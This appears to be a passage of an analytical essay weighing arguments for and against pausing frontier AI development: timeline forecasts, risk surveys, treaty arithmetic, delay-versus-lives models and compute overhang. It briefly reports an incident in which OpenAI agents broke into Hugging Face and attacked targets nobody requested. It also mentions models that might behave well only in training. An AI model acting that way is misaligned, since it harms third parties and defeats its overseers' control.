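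The AI Futures Project, which produced the scenario *AI 2027*, focuses on when AI could automate AI research. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2025 forecast, led by the project's Eli Lifland, with medians from 2028 to 2033 for that milestone. A system could automate AI research without being able to do most other jobs, so these dates can be right even if the Forecasting Research Institute's panel is right about 2050.

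Many short forecasts rely on measurements by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and finds the length of task that a model completes half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put this "time horizon" at 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released that November. METR later corrected its method, which lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. In May 2026 it estimated the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything longer.

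Getting from these figures to a date requires two more guesses. The first is the rate of growth. Going from 16 hours to a working month of about 167 hours takes 3.4 doublings. That would take ten months at METR's measured pace since 2024, one doubling every 89 days, and nearly two years at the average pace since 2019, one every 196 days. The second guess is which length of task would amount to AGI, which the measurements can't determine. Success half the time on tidy, well-specified tasks may also be a poor guide to performance on messy work where mistakes have serious consequences. MIRI, which expects superintelligence fairly soon, considers attempts to match such trends to "human-level intelligence" almost purely speculative.

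Past forecasts have been wrong in both directions. *If Anyone Builds It* recounts that the Metaculus date for general AI moved from 2049 to 2037 to 2033 between 2021 and 2023. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI systems did so in July of that year. Yudkowsky and Soares take such cases to show that the speed of progress keeps surprising experts, but they leave out cases where progress was slower than predicted. In 1965 the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that machines would be able to do any work a person can do within twenty years. *AI 2027*'s lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, said seven months after its publication that progress had been somewhat slower than in the scenario and that he now expected AGI around 2030. The Metaculus date has moved by only about a year since 2023.

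### How likely a catastrophe is

Campaigners most often cite a survey by the research group AI Impacts of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences (Grace et al., *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). Scher and colleagues note that 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)" outcome if AI came to outperform people at every task. The median answer was 5%.

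Grace and colleagues also asked about extinction directly, with different wordings for different respondents. Some estimated the chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Their median answer was 5%, and a minority who gave very high figures raised the mean to about 16%. Others estimated the chance that this would happen because people could not control advanced AI. Their median answer was 10%, even though this is only one way the first outcome could happen and so can't be more likely. The groups contained different people, but the result still suggests that many respondents had not worked out their answers beforehand.

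Wording had an even larger effect on dates. The same researchers gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every *task* by 2047, but of being able to take over every *occupation* only by 2116. Since an occupation is roughly a set of tasks, the two dates should be close together. Only about 15% of the people invited took part, and those who worry about AI may have been more or less willing to answer than others.

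Individual estimates are also hard to compare because they cover different outcomes. Scher and colleagues quote Yoshua Bengio's 20% for an outcome that "turns out catastrophic" and Dario Amodei's 10 to 25% for something going badly wrong "on the scale of human civilization". Both could include disasters that most people survive, whereas Hubinger's figure is for everyone dying within ten years.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to basing policy on such estimates in *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy* (2024). An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from past crashes, and an astronomer can calculate an asteroid's path from physics, but extinction by AI has no past cases and no accepted theory from which to estimate its probability. A forecaster's good record on elections or prices is also weak evidence of skill at predicting an event that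 has never happened. These objections are a strong reason not to treat an estimate of 10% as a measurement, but a weaker reason to ignore the danger, since a government that disregards the estimate and lets development continue has also made a judgement about the risk.

Scher and colleagues call a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable and argue that governments already guard strictly against risks hundreds of times less likely, as in nuclear power. Tolerating a 10% risk would be very unusual if the figure were known to be right. But nuclear engineers can base their estimates partly on the failure rates of pumps and valves, and nobody can estimate the risk from superintelligence that way.

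### If a treaty takes three years

A simple calculation shows how much the timeline matters. Suppose that governments need three years to agree on a treaty and bring it into force, that the treaty then reliably prevents AGI, and that AGI has the same chance of arriving in every year until it does. If the median arrival is *m* years away, the chance that AGI comes first is

1 − 2^(−3/*m*).

The two Metaculus dates and the experts' date of 2050 are roughly 2, 6 and 24 years from October 2026. If those are the median times to AGI, the probability that AGI comes before the treaty is about 65%, 29% and 8%, respectively.

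The assumption most likely to be wrong is that the yearly chance is constant. If AGI requires many steps that build on one another, the chance should rise as work progresses. If AGI will come either soon from present methods or much later, after a new discovery, the chance should fall each year it doesn't arrive. The table keeps each median fixed and shows the results when the yearly chance rises in proportion to the time elapsed or falls in inverse proportion to its square root.

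| Median arrival | Constant chance | Rising chance | Falling chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years away | 65% | 79% | 57% |
| 6 years away | 29% | 16% | 39% |
| 24 years away | 8% | 1% | 22% |

Someone whose median forecast for AGI is around 2050 may have a fairly good reason to hurry a treaty or almost none, depending on how they spread probability across earlier and later years.

The same arithmetic shows the effect of waiting. With a constant yearly chance of AGI, starting the negotiations a year later raises the probability that AGI arrives before the treaty by about 10 percentage points if the median is 2 years away, by 8 if it is 6 and by 3 if it is 24. If the median is only one year away, the increase is about 6 points, smaller than at two years, because the treaty would probably have come too late even without the delay.

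Short timelines make action more urgent but a slow remedy less useful. Suppose AGI without a treaty carries a 10% risk of catastrophe. If the median forecast puts AGI 6 years away, the treaty takes effect in time in 71% of cases and can lower the risk by at most about 7 percentage points. If the median is 2 years away, it can lower the risk by at most about 3.5 points. Anyone who expects AGI in two years should therefore prefer measures that take weeks or months, even if they are less thorough.

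### From a short timeline to a halt

A person can expect AGI by 2028 and still oppose a pause. Many accelerationists have short timelines and treat them as a reason to build faster. Short timelines justify a pause only if the risk is high, a pause would lower that risk, and governments could enforce the pause.

A review in Lawfare argued that Yudkowsky and Soares had left three questions about the risk open: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists. People who regard AI as a normal technology would answer all three far more optimistically. The philosopher William MacAskill takes the danger seriously but rejects the ban. In *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a critic argued that a double-digit chance of ruin would be enough to condemn the race. MacAskill answered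 that the book's argument does not rest on a 10% risk, and that he knew nobody who believed both that the risk was 10% and that only a global moratorium could reduce it. Scher and colleagues, who work at MIRI, come close to that position. They say that a 10% risk should be enough to motivate a halt and that no other plan is acceptable. The disagreement is then mostly about the alternatives. If safety research, regulation and better defences could cut a 10% risk to 2%, a ban could reduce it by only the remaining two percentage points.

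Whether a pause lowers the risk depends on what people do with the time. Scher and colleagues expect alignment to be a hard technical problem and think that even five years might not be enough. They would lift the halt only once certain conditions were met, such as a record of solving alignment problems over several years and a consensus that the methods work. A short pause might suffice if AI could do much of this research, as some companies hope. Scher and colleagues call relying on that "an irresponsible gamble", because early AGI may be too weak to solve the problem quickly or too untrustworthy to be given the work.

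They also argue that governments should not wait until the danger is plain. As long as nobody has trained a dangerous system, inspectors only need to monitor training. Once one exists, they must also control every computer that could run it. While governments wait, chips spread and states may build secret facilities, so "the window for establishing robust verification and monitoring regimes narrows". This argument is more specific than most claims about a closing window, because it includes a mechanism and does not depend on a predicted date for AGI.

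Their draft treaty would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, somewhat less than the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 required, and monitor those above 10²². But they estimate that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given level of ability to a third every year. After three years of negotiation, a run just under the limit could therefore produce a model that would take 27 times the limit to train today. Sudden advances could increase that factor, since the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was worth about two years of ordinary progress.

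The draft therefore restricts research as well, which is harder to inspect than chips. Scher and colleagues hope that interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies could keep track of the people with the necessary skills, since there are only thousands or tens of thousands of them. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) examines how inspectors might do this but leaves open which research a treaty should prohibit. Until governments decide that, nobody can say how many harmless projects would be banned too.

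One country can't halt AI development alone. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A deal between the two countries, without enforcement elsewhere, might gain a couple of years. TechRadar reported that in September 2026 Washington rejected a slowdown and Beijing dismissed calls for one as "fearmongering".

The draft treaty relies on export controls, then sanctions, then other means of disruption against countries that stay outside it. Yudkowsky's defenders on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out that Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007 without starting a war. Another commenter replied that in both cases a nuclear power had attacked a country without nuclear weapons, and that nobody was suggesting bombing Russia in response to Putin's actions. Scher and colleagues admit that the political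 will for their treaty does not exist and that the treaty might fail even if governments signed it. Leaders who suspected a secret project could then weigh the danger it posed against abandoning the treaty and building superintelligence first.

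## The argument that delay costs lives

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, wrote in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and that preventing an AI that would have saved people is "a form of murder". He thought AI could prevent deaths from causes including car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in war. Dario Amodei, who now wants slower development, has made the point more gently by recalling that his father died of an illness that doctors learned to treat a few years later.

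### Andreessen and the effective accelerationists

Andreessen had set out the hopeful side of his case four months earlier in *Why AI Will Save the World*, published by a16z. He expected AI to help create new medicines, and thought it might cause "the most dramatic and sustained economic boom of all time". He argued that higher productivity would lower prices, and that people would spend the savings on other things, which would create jobs. He called the development of AI a moral obligation. In the manifesto he also cited the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that the creators of a technology keep about 2% of the value it produces. If that holds for AI, the public would bear nearly all the loss from a delay.

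His best historical example is nuclear power, which he says governments held back out of excessive caution. The warning is fair because the people harmed by the absence of a technology are hard to identify, which makes them easy to overlook. But neither essay estimates how many people would die because of a year's delay, or when AI would start to save lives.

Andreessen also does not weigh those lives against the risk of extinction, because he thinks there is no such risk. He argues that AI is mathematics and code that people own and control, so the idea that it will decide to kill humanity is a "category error". This sets *p* to zero in the inequality *pL* > *C*, so any harm from delay is enough to defeat the case for a pause. His reason is weak, because a system doesn't have to be alive to do great damage. Hinton called a break-in by OpenAI agents a "little Chernobyl".

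404 Media accused Andreessen of fighting a straw man. Fortune (2023) asked whether anybody seriously wanted to slow AI in science and medicine, and what he thought about the lives that AI might end. But a long halt to frontier AI could unintentionally delay treatments if general models turn out to be the ones that find them.

Andreessen listed Beff Jezos and bayeslord, two pseudonymous founders of effective accelerationism, among his "patron saints", but their argument is quite different from his. Their *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (2022) starts from a theory in physics that matter tends to rearrange itself to capture and use more energy, and that life is one result. According to the extracts in Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good*, the movement aims to follow the "will of the universe" towards larger and smarter civilisations. On this view, the harm of delay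 is lost growth, regardless of who lives or dies. This is a poor argument for hurrying, because a physical tendency need not be good, and a strong one would not need much help.

### Whose window is closing

The version about lives is much stronger. Someone who is 85 or has an incurable cancer can benefit from an AI-designed treatment only if it arrives within a few years. For that person, T is the date of death, and the loss is irreversible.

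However, there is no single T for everybody. People die every day, and would at about the same rate next year and the year after, so the argument doesn't make 2026 more urgent than any other year. It is easier to assess than most arguments from a closing window, because a steady death toll can be weighed against a risk.

About 62 million people die each year, out of a world population of about 8.2 billion. If advanced AI would end all those deaths, then about 0.76% of the people now alive would die because of a year's delay. The delay is worth it only if it lowers the probability of extinction by more than about 0.76 percentage points. Waiting a year would save lives on average if safety research cut the risk from 10% to 9% in that time, but would lose lives if it cut the risk from 5% to 4.5%.

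If AI would prevent only a tenth of deaths, the break-even point falls to 0.076 percentage points. It also falls if future generations count, because extinction would prevent their lives and a year's delay mostly would not. If humanity's survival would mean 100 billion future people, roughly twelve for each person alive today, the break-even point is 0.057 percentage points even if AI would end all deaths, and under 0.006 if it would prevent a tenth of them.

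This calculation counts all deaths equally, although people who die in an ordinary year are on average much older than those who would die in an extinction. The age difference would be another reason for patience if AI offered only normal lifespans, but it would hardly matter if AI let everyone live for centuries.

### When future generations count

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) opens by describing a much larger loss from delay. If humanity eventually settles other galaxies, the energy of their stars could support enormous populations. Even on his conservative estimate, each second of delay loses the potential for more than 10¹⁴ human lives.

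Bostrom concluded that safety matters far more than speed, even though the argument sounds like the strongest possible case for speed. Galaxies last for billions of years. A delay of ten million years would use up 1% of a future lasting a billion years, whereas extinction would lose all of it. Reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point is therefore worth a delay of about ten million years. By the same reasoning, a one-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by a ten-millionth of a percentage point.

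That conclusion needs some correction, because humanity also faces dangers while it waits. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) compares the one-off risk of deploying AGI with the continuing risk from everything else, such as nuclear war. Waiting makes sense as long as a year of safety work removes more risk than other dangers add in that year. If other dangers carry a 0.1% risk of extinction each year, and safety work cuts the risk from AGI by a tenth each year, humanity should deploy AGI once its risk has fallen to about 1%. Binder was surprised at how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and warned that people who care mainly about their own survival should be willing to gamble more.

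### When only people now alive count

More than twenty years after *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2026) asks in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* what would be best for existing people, leaving future generations aside. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who must decide whether and when to have a dangerous operation. He rejects the comparison between building superintelligence and playing Russian roulette.

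His simplest model offers a choice between launching superintelligence at once and never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 more years to live. With it, Bostrom supposes that medicine could keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when

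(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

or when *x* is below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

A choice between now and never is artificial, so the next model lets the date vary. People die at a yearly rate *m*₀ before the launch and *m*₁ after it, while safety research lowers the chance of catastrophe at a rate *r*. Waiting then increases life expectancy until that chance has fallen to

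(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*).

The starting risk affects only how long this takes. Bostrom sets the death rate *m*₀ at 1/40, or 2.5% a year, so that people have 40 years left on average. This is reasonable for comparing developing AI now with never developing it, but it greatly exaggerates the deaths caused by a short delay. At that rate, about 200 million people would die next year. The real number is less than a third of that, because most people now alive will die decades from now. The table applies his formula to a starting risk of 20%, with his death rate and with the actual one.

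| Yearly fall in AI risk | Risk at launch, 2.5% death rate | Wait | Risk at launch, 0.76% death rate | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | none | 12% | 10.6 years |
| 10% | 19% | 0.7 years | 6% | 11.3 years |
| 20% | 10% | 3.2 years | 3% | 8.6 years |
| 50% | 3% | 2.6 years | 1% | 4.4 years |

The death rate of people now alive will rise as they age, which would slightly shorten the longer waits. Even so, if safety research cuts the risk by a tenth each year, the best wait is about ten years, compared with eight months at Bostrom's death rate. As Bostrom found, very fast and very slow safety progress both still favour an earlier launch, because the work is either soon finished or hardly worth waiting for. But his finding that the best delays are usually short depends heavily on the death rate he chose.

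Bostrom's later models keep that rate and add other considerations. People should wait longer if they care less about the distant future or are reluctant to gamble the life they have, but not as long if life after superintelligence would also be much better. He expects safety research to go fastest just after AGI becomes available, when researchers can study the real system and use it to help them. He therefore recommends moving quickly to AGI and then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment, a policy he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In one of his scenarios, where AGI would otherwise take five years, the best plan is to launch it after 1.3 years.

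He also considers tests that give imperfect information about whether a system is safe. The best plan then has no fixed launch date. Developers launch early if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing. This is hard to reconcile with any deadline for a pause or a launch.

### Replies to Bostrom

In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls the accelerationism he finds in Bostrom's paper "abhorrent" in present circumstances. He is 58 and describes the danger in terms of his own chances of living to 65. So he shares Bostrom's concern for people now alive, and at least part of their disagreement must be about how likely AI is to kill those people.

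One commenter on the forum LessWrong accepted the calculation in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* but thought it had almost no relevance to policy, because it was "assuming away almost all moral and practical problems". The commenter expected people to remember only the surgery metaphor and a vague sense that acceleration is good. A reply, apparently by Bostrom, defended the paper as a study of one element in a more complicated moral view. That seems fair, since Bostrom says in the paper that his models do not by themselves support any policy. He had also meant to analyse the interests of future generations, but he wrote in his opening note to the forum version that this work "might never get done".

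A more basic weakness of the surgery metaphor is that a patient accepts the risk of an operation for herself, whereas whoever launches superintelligence accepts it for eight billion people, many of them young and healthy. Bostrom recognises that the old, the sick and the poor should generally prefer an earlier launch than others, and he argues that giving extra weight to the worst-off favours launching sooner. Someone who thinks that 70 or so years make a full life would disagree, because on that view the young have the most to lose. Bostrom doubts that people would still hold that view if old age brought no illness or loneliness.

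Bostrom cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over to show that old people value their lives. More than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. This may also suggest that they would be reluctant to risk the year itself. But Bostrom's gamble offers them centuries as well as health, so the study doesn't show whether they would take it.

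An average also doesn't show how the benefits are distributed. Bostrom notes in passing that the chance of doom could be read as the share of humanity that a launch would kill. On that reading, his simplest model would favour a launch certain to kill 96% of people, because the survivors would live long enough to raise the average. A higher average life expectancy is not enough to justify a launch, and Bostrom does not claim that it is.

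### What the lost wealth is worth

Andreessen also argues that delay means lost prosperity. The economist Charles Jones, in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), asks how long a society should run an AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. According to Bostrom's summary, the answer depends very strongly on how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer.

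The extinction risk worth accepting for faster growth depends strongly on how much extra consumption adds to well-being. Suppose AI raises consumption by 10% a year but carries a 1% yearly risk of extinction, growth stops if people switch the AI off, and people value a year of life at six times what they consume in a year. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, society should run the AI for 40 years and accept a 33% chance of extinction. If each doubling adds only half as much as the last, society should switch the AI off after about four and a half years and accept a risk of about 4%. Economists have not settled which assumption is closer to the truth, so an argument based on wealth alone can support almost any policy between these two.

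Jones also finds that people should tolerate much more risk if AI lowers death rates, because extra years of life lose value more slowly than extra consumption and are the same kind of good that extinction would take away. The case against delay therefore depends mainly on AI's medical benefits.

### What AI has done for medicine so far

In June 2025, researchers working with the drug company Insilico Medicine reported trial results in *Nature Medicine* for rentosertib, a treatment for a fatal scarring of the lungs. Insilico had used AI both to choose the target protein and to design the molecule. Patients on the highest dose gained an average of 98 millilitres of lung capacity in twelve weeks, while those on a placebo lost 20. The trial had only 71 patients, divided among four groups, and was designed mainly to test safety. Insilico had taken about 18 months to find the candidate drug and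 more than four further years to reach this result, and larger trials were still to come.

A Swedish trial of AI in breast screening, with more than 100,000 women, began in 2021. By 2025, its researchers had reported that radiologists using AI found 29% more cancers and had 44% less reading to do. The final results, published in *The Lancet* in 2026, included 82 cancers diagnosed between screenings among the women screened with AI and 93 among the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Researchers will need more years to learn whether screening with AI reduces deaths.

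These results are promising, but they are far from preventing even a tenth of deaths. Both also came from specialised systems, which a limit on training frontier models would not have restricted.

Drug trials usually take years, and roughly nine in ten drugs that enter them fail. Treatments that work may still not reach the people who need them. Tuberculosis killed about 1.2 million people in 2024, according to the World Health Organization, although doctors have had drugs that cure it since around 1950. Bostrom similarly doubts that systems just short of AGI would lower death rates quickly, because medical innovations need long trials and then more time to spread. Yet in his models, the death rate falls to that of a 20-year-old as soon as superintelligence is launched.

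If every treatment takes ten years to reach patients, a year's pause still postpones all of them by a year, so the lag alone does not reduce the harm from delay. But the people harmed are those who would have died ten years from now. Most people who are already very old or ill would have died before the treatments arrived, with or without a pause, which weakens the claim that there is still time to save them. Delay also does less harm if trials and clinics are the bottleneck, because inventing drugs faster would mostly leave more of them waiting to be tested and delivered.

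Superintelligence might find ways to speed up clinical trials. Governments authorised the first Covid-19 vaccines within a year of scientists publishing the virus's genetic sequence, so trials can go much faster when money and political will are plentiful. Trials of treatments for ageing would be harder to speed up, because researchers must wait to see whether people live longer.

Medical progress without AGI would strengthen the case for waiting. Bostrom gives the example of people becoming confident that the rate of age-related decline will fall by 90% within five years. They could then wait 50 years for safer AGI with a lower risk of death than waiting ten years carries today. Specialised AI might produce such a breakthrough, so someone who wants frontier AI paused has a good reason to want medical AI to go faster.

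## The argument that building now is safer than building later

Some AI developers have argued that a pause would delay AI and could also raise the risk that campaigners want to lower. OpenAI argued in 2023 that starting early would leave less spare computing power for a sudden jump in capability. Anthropic argued that researchers can learn to make powerful AI safe only by working on powerful AI. It has since added that if careful developers stop, careless ones will lead. Any one of these claims could be true without the others.

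### Spare computing power

Sam Altman published OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* in February 2023, a month before the pause letter. He wanted a gradual transition, in which companies release successively stronger systems and people have time to understand them, adapt the economy and write rules. He distinguished between how soon AGI would arrive and how fast the "takeoff" from the first AGI to much more powerful successors would be. He wrote that many at OpenAI thought the safest combination was "short timelines and slow takeoff speeds".

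He gave two reasons why an early AGI would be safer. Coordination seemed easier, and there would be less of a compute overhang, meaning unused computing power that builds up and then allows a sudden jump in AI capabilities. On this view, computing power may not stay scarce enough to keep such a jump small.

A pause can create an overhang too. Suppose the largest training run that a company can afford grows fivefold a year. If governments stop training for six months while companies go on buying chips, the next run can be about 2.2 times (√5) as large as the last. If a company trains its largest model only once a year, each run is already five times as large as the last, and the pause could make the next one about eleven times as large.

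The model trained after the pause would be no larger than the one the company would have trained by then anyway, so the overhang doesn't make any danger arrive sooner. But the world would lose the slightly smaller models in between, on which researchers might have noticed a problem while it was still mild. The jump in size is dangerous if a harmful ability first appears between the old size and the new one, and the company goes straight to the largest run it can afford. Regulators could reduce the danger by making companies train and test intermediate models first.

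Two comparisons suggest that a 2.2-fold jump is fairly modest. According to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company decided in October 2024 to reassess its models comprehensively after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", which counts better algorithms as extra computing power, or after six months of other improvements. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* gives a best guess that AGI needs 10,000 times more effective compute than AI that could readily do a fifth of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value. That gap is about thirteen doublings, and a 2.2-fold jump is a little over one. But one doubling could matter a great deal if it enabled a model to do AI research by itself.

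Algorithms would also improve during a pause on training. The table combines fivefold growth in affordable computing power with Scher and colleagues' estimate that better algorithms reduce the computing power required by two-thirds each year.

| What continues during the pause | Jump after six months | Jump after two years |
|---|---|---|
| Chip buying and algorithm research | 3.9 times | 225 times |
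| Chip buying only | 2.2 times | 25 times |
| Algorithm research only | 1.7 times | 9 times |
| Neither | none | none |

If chip production and algorithm research stop along with training, the whole curve shifts later and hardly any overhang builds up, although companies could still pool their existing chips or train for longer. Chip production is easier to inspect than algorithm research, but if only chip production and training stop, there is still a ninefold jump after two years. Holden Karnofsky wrote in 2023 that the world would pause if it were up to him, but he was much less sure about partial pauses. In *We're not ready* he guessed, without confidence, that a partial pause could be bad if algorithms kept improving.

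The two-year figures are probably too high. The training runs that developers can afford grow partly because budgets grow, and investors may not pay for ever larger clusters that nobody is allowed to use. The essayist wolajacy feared that a pause would scare investors away for years. If it did, the overhang would be much smaller, so opponents of a pause weaken their objection about the overhang when they also argue that a pause would drive away investment.

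Building AGI early can also leave an overhang. In a LessWrong discussion of *Sam Altman Planning for AGI and Beyond*, one reader pointed out that companies in 2023 were nowhere near the limit of what they could spend, so an AGI built soon would leave plenty of room to scale up quickly. Anthropic wrote that year that training a leading model still cost far less than the Hubble Space Telescope, which supports this point. Another reader replied that Altman was probably thinking of a ten-year delay, after which AGI might run on a small cluster or even a laptop. AI could improve abruptly in either way. Starting early avoids a jump caused by better chips but makes a jump caused by higher spending more likely.

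OpenAI's later conduct doesn't fit the argument well. In January 2025 it announced Stargate, a plan to invest $500 billion in American data centres over four years. Readers in the same LessWrong discussion had already asked why anyone worried about an overhang would raise money to make more AI chips, and suspected Altman of rationalising what he already wanted to do. OpenAI could answer that chips in constant use are not an overhang. But Altman's case for starting early depended on computing power being limited when AGI arrived, and the company has worked hard to remove that limit. The argument may have been right in 2023, but it is a poor reason for OpenAI to hurry now.

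Altman's claim about coordination came into doubt sooner. One reader thought that ChatGPT's release had sped up the race between companies, shortening timelines but making coordination harder.

### Learning by building

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), published two weeks before the date on the pause letter, gives four reasons safety research needs the largest models. The most serious problems may appear only in systems close to human level. Some safety methods work only on large models. One is Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and corrects its own answers using written principles. Researchers also need to see how their methods change as models grow. Finally, if large models turn out to be very dangerous, somebody will have to produce convincing evidence of it, and that probably requires having a large model.

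Anthropic admitted that it faces a difficult trade-off, because research meant to improve safety could speed up the release of dangerous technology. It trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and initially used it for research instead of releasing it. The company began offering Claude to the public once the best public models had nearly caught up.

The four reasons support giving safety researchers access to frontier models, but they don't explain why companies should build new ones quickly. Researchers also need time to learn from each model. Anthropic (2026) supported a long laboratory trial of whether its models could help people make biological weapons, but the results were ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Slower development would have let the researchers finish while their results still applied to the latest models.

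The argument requires a safety-minded company to keep up with its rivals. *The Checklist*, an Anthropic researcher's plan for the company's safety work, therefore treats a shortage of computing power or a botched training run as a threat to safety. If rivals speed up, the company must speed up too, even if it has learned little from its last model.

### Nora Belrose's case against a pause

The AI researcher Nora Belrose argued in *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023) that a pause would weaken alignment research, make a fast takeoff more likely, and push AI development underground or into countries with looser rules.

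Her evidence about research came from the period before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, which she called the last "pause". Alignment researchers had no general system to experiment on and worked mostly on theory. MIRI, which led much of that work, later admitted that its efforts had failed. The comparison is loose, because researchers in a pause that began in 2023 would have kept GPT-4, a far better object of study than anything they had in 2019.

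Belrose had anticipated this, arguing that GPT-4 was already so well aligned that researchers would have had little left to learn from it. She was also optimistic about later models, because researchers can read and change every number inside a neural network, which nobody can do with a brain, and because she expected ordinary training to remove any secret plan to do harm. Some readers objected that existing tools could not distinguish a model that behaves well everywhere from one that behaves well only in training. She agreed that this was the important question but thought the evidence from language models was encouraging so far.

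An incident in July 2026 counts against her optimism. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Amodei stresses that they attacked targets nobody had asked them to. But the incident also supports her claim about learning, because researchers who had only GPT-4 could not have observed a swarm of agents doing this.

On overhang, Belrose assumed that governments would find it too hard to restrict chips because chips have many other uses. The computing power available for a given sum had been doubling every two and a half years. At that rate, AI systems would become 16 times faster during a ten-year pause and 256 times faster during a twenty-year one. The six-month pause proposed in the 2023 letter would add only about 15%, so her overhang argument is much stronger against a long pause.

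Belrose conceded that governments could lift a pause gradually, but said the computing power developers could legally use would still grow faster than it would have without a pause. That is true, but the difference may be tolerable. If the size of affordable training runs grows fivefold a year, and regulators spread the catch-up from a six-month pause over two years, runs would grow about 7.5-fold a year during that time. Belrose doubted that politicians would lift a pause in such an orderly way. She expected its end to become a culture-war issue, with progress in countries outside the pause setting a deadline for lifting it. Campaigners who had asked for more time would then face a deadline themselves.

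A reader on LessWrong rejected the burden of proof Belrose placed on supporters of a pause. The reader wrote that most technologies carry almost no risk of catastrophe, so anyone who grants that AI carries a significant risk has already supplied most of the proof. The reader thought the main question was whether other countries would join. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a critic described a pause as a stop-gap until governments agreed on stronger international rules. Belrose answered that calling a pause a stop-gap doesn't guarantee a global agreement, and that people should also ask what happens if none follows.

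That answer is hard to rebut for anyone proposing a pause in one country. But Belrose also opposed a global pause, because she feared that a body strong enough to enforce it could become a permanent tyranny. How much power that body would need depends on what it has to control. Inspecting a few chip factories and some very large data centres would not obviously require a world government. Policing algorithm research would come closer to requiring one, but a long pause without such policing would leave much of the overhang in place.

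### If careful developers stop

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, of September 2023, looked like an alternative to a pause on a fixed date. The company would define dangerous capability levels in advance, and the safeguards each required. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original commitment to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's progress outran its safety procedures. *RSPs are pauses done right* argued that such policies gave companies and governments something concrete to adopt, whereas pause campaigners asked for nothing clear. It described a hypothetical company that could not train larger models until it understood the inner workings of its existing ones, and so moved its resources into that research.

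In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the pause commitment. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone" if competitors were "blazing ahead", as Futurism reported. The new *Responsible Scaling Policy* argues that if one developer paused while others went on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and careful companies would lose their ability to do safety research. The company added that this situation had not yet arisen.

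Anthropic's old pledge was never quite unconditional, though people often describe it that way. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, trace an escape clause through its versions. In 2023 the company could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version allowed it to lower its safeguards if a rival was about to reach a dangerous level without equivalent safeguards. Karnofsky, who led the 2026 revision, acknowledged in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that readers could easily have got the impression that the company was making a commitment it could not later escape. Zvi's list of abandoned commitments, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, includes one not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous.

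The February policy still provides for delay in two cases. Anthropic will hold back a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay, if necessary, to match its competitors' safeguards when all of them can show they have catastrophic risk under control. Neither case covers a close race against careless rivals, which is when a pause would matter most.

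Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about the change but came to see some merit in it. In their view, a company that expects never to keep a promise does better to say so, and the old rules gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had reached a dangerous level. But they also point out that actually pausing would have shown that Anthropic took the risk seriously, and might have prompted the joint action it said was missing.

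Whether a pause by one careful developer would backfire depends on how far ahead that developer is, how much more careful it is than its rivals, and whether its example changes what they do. Anthropic has not published estimates of any of these. Any company that thinks itself more responsible than its rivals can make the same argument, and if all of them do, nobody stops, even if everyone would prefer to. This is a good reason for rules that bind every developer, but a weak reason for any of them to build faster. Anthropic says that outside bodies should judge the safety of all frontier companies, and Williams and Freund think the company's own argument implies that it should push harder for regulation.

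### When should slowing begin?

All three arguments leave room for slowing down later. Altman wrote that companies would probably need to coordinate a slowdown "at critical junctures", and that AI able to speed up its own development might change the world surprisingly fast. In *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, the blogger Scott Alexander compared Altman's statement to an imaginary one in which ExxonMobil promises to do everything environmentalists want once climate change becomes a real threat.

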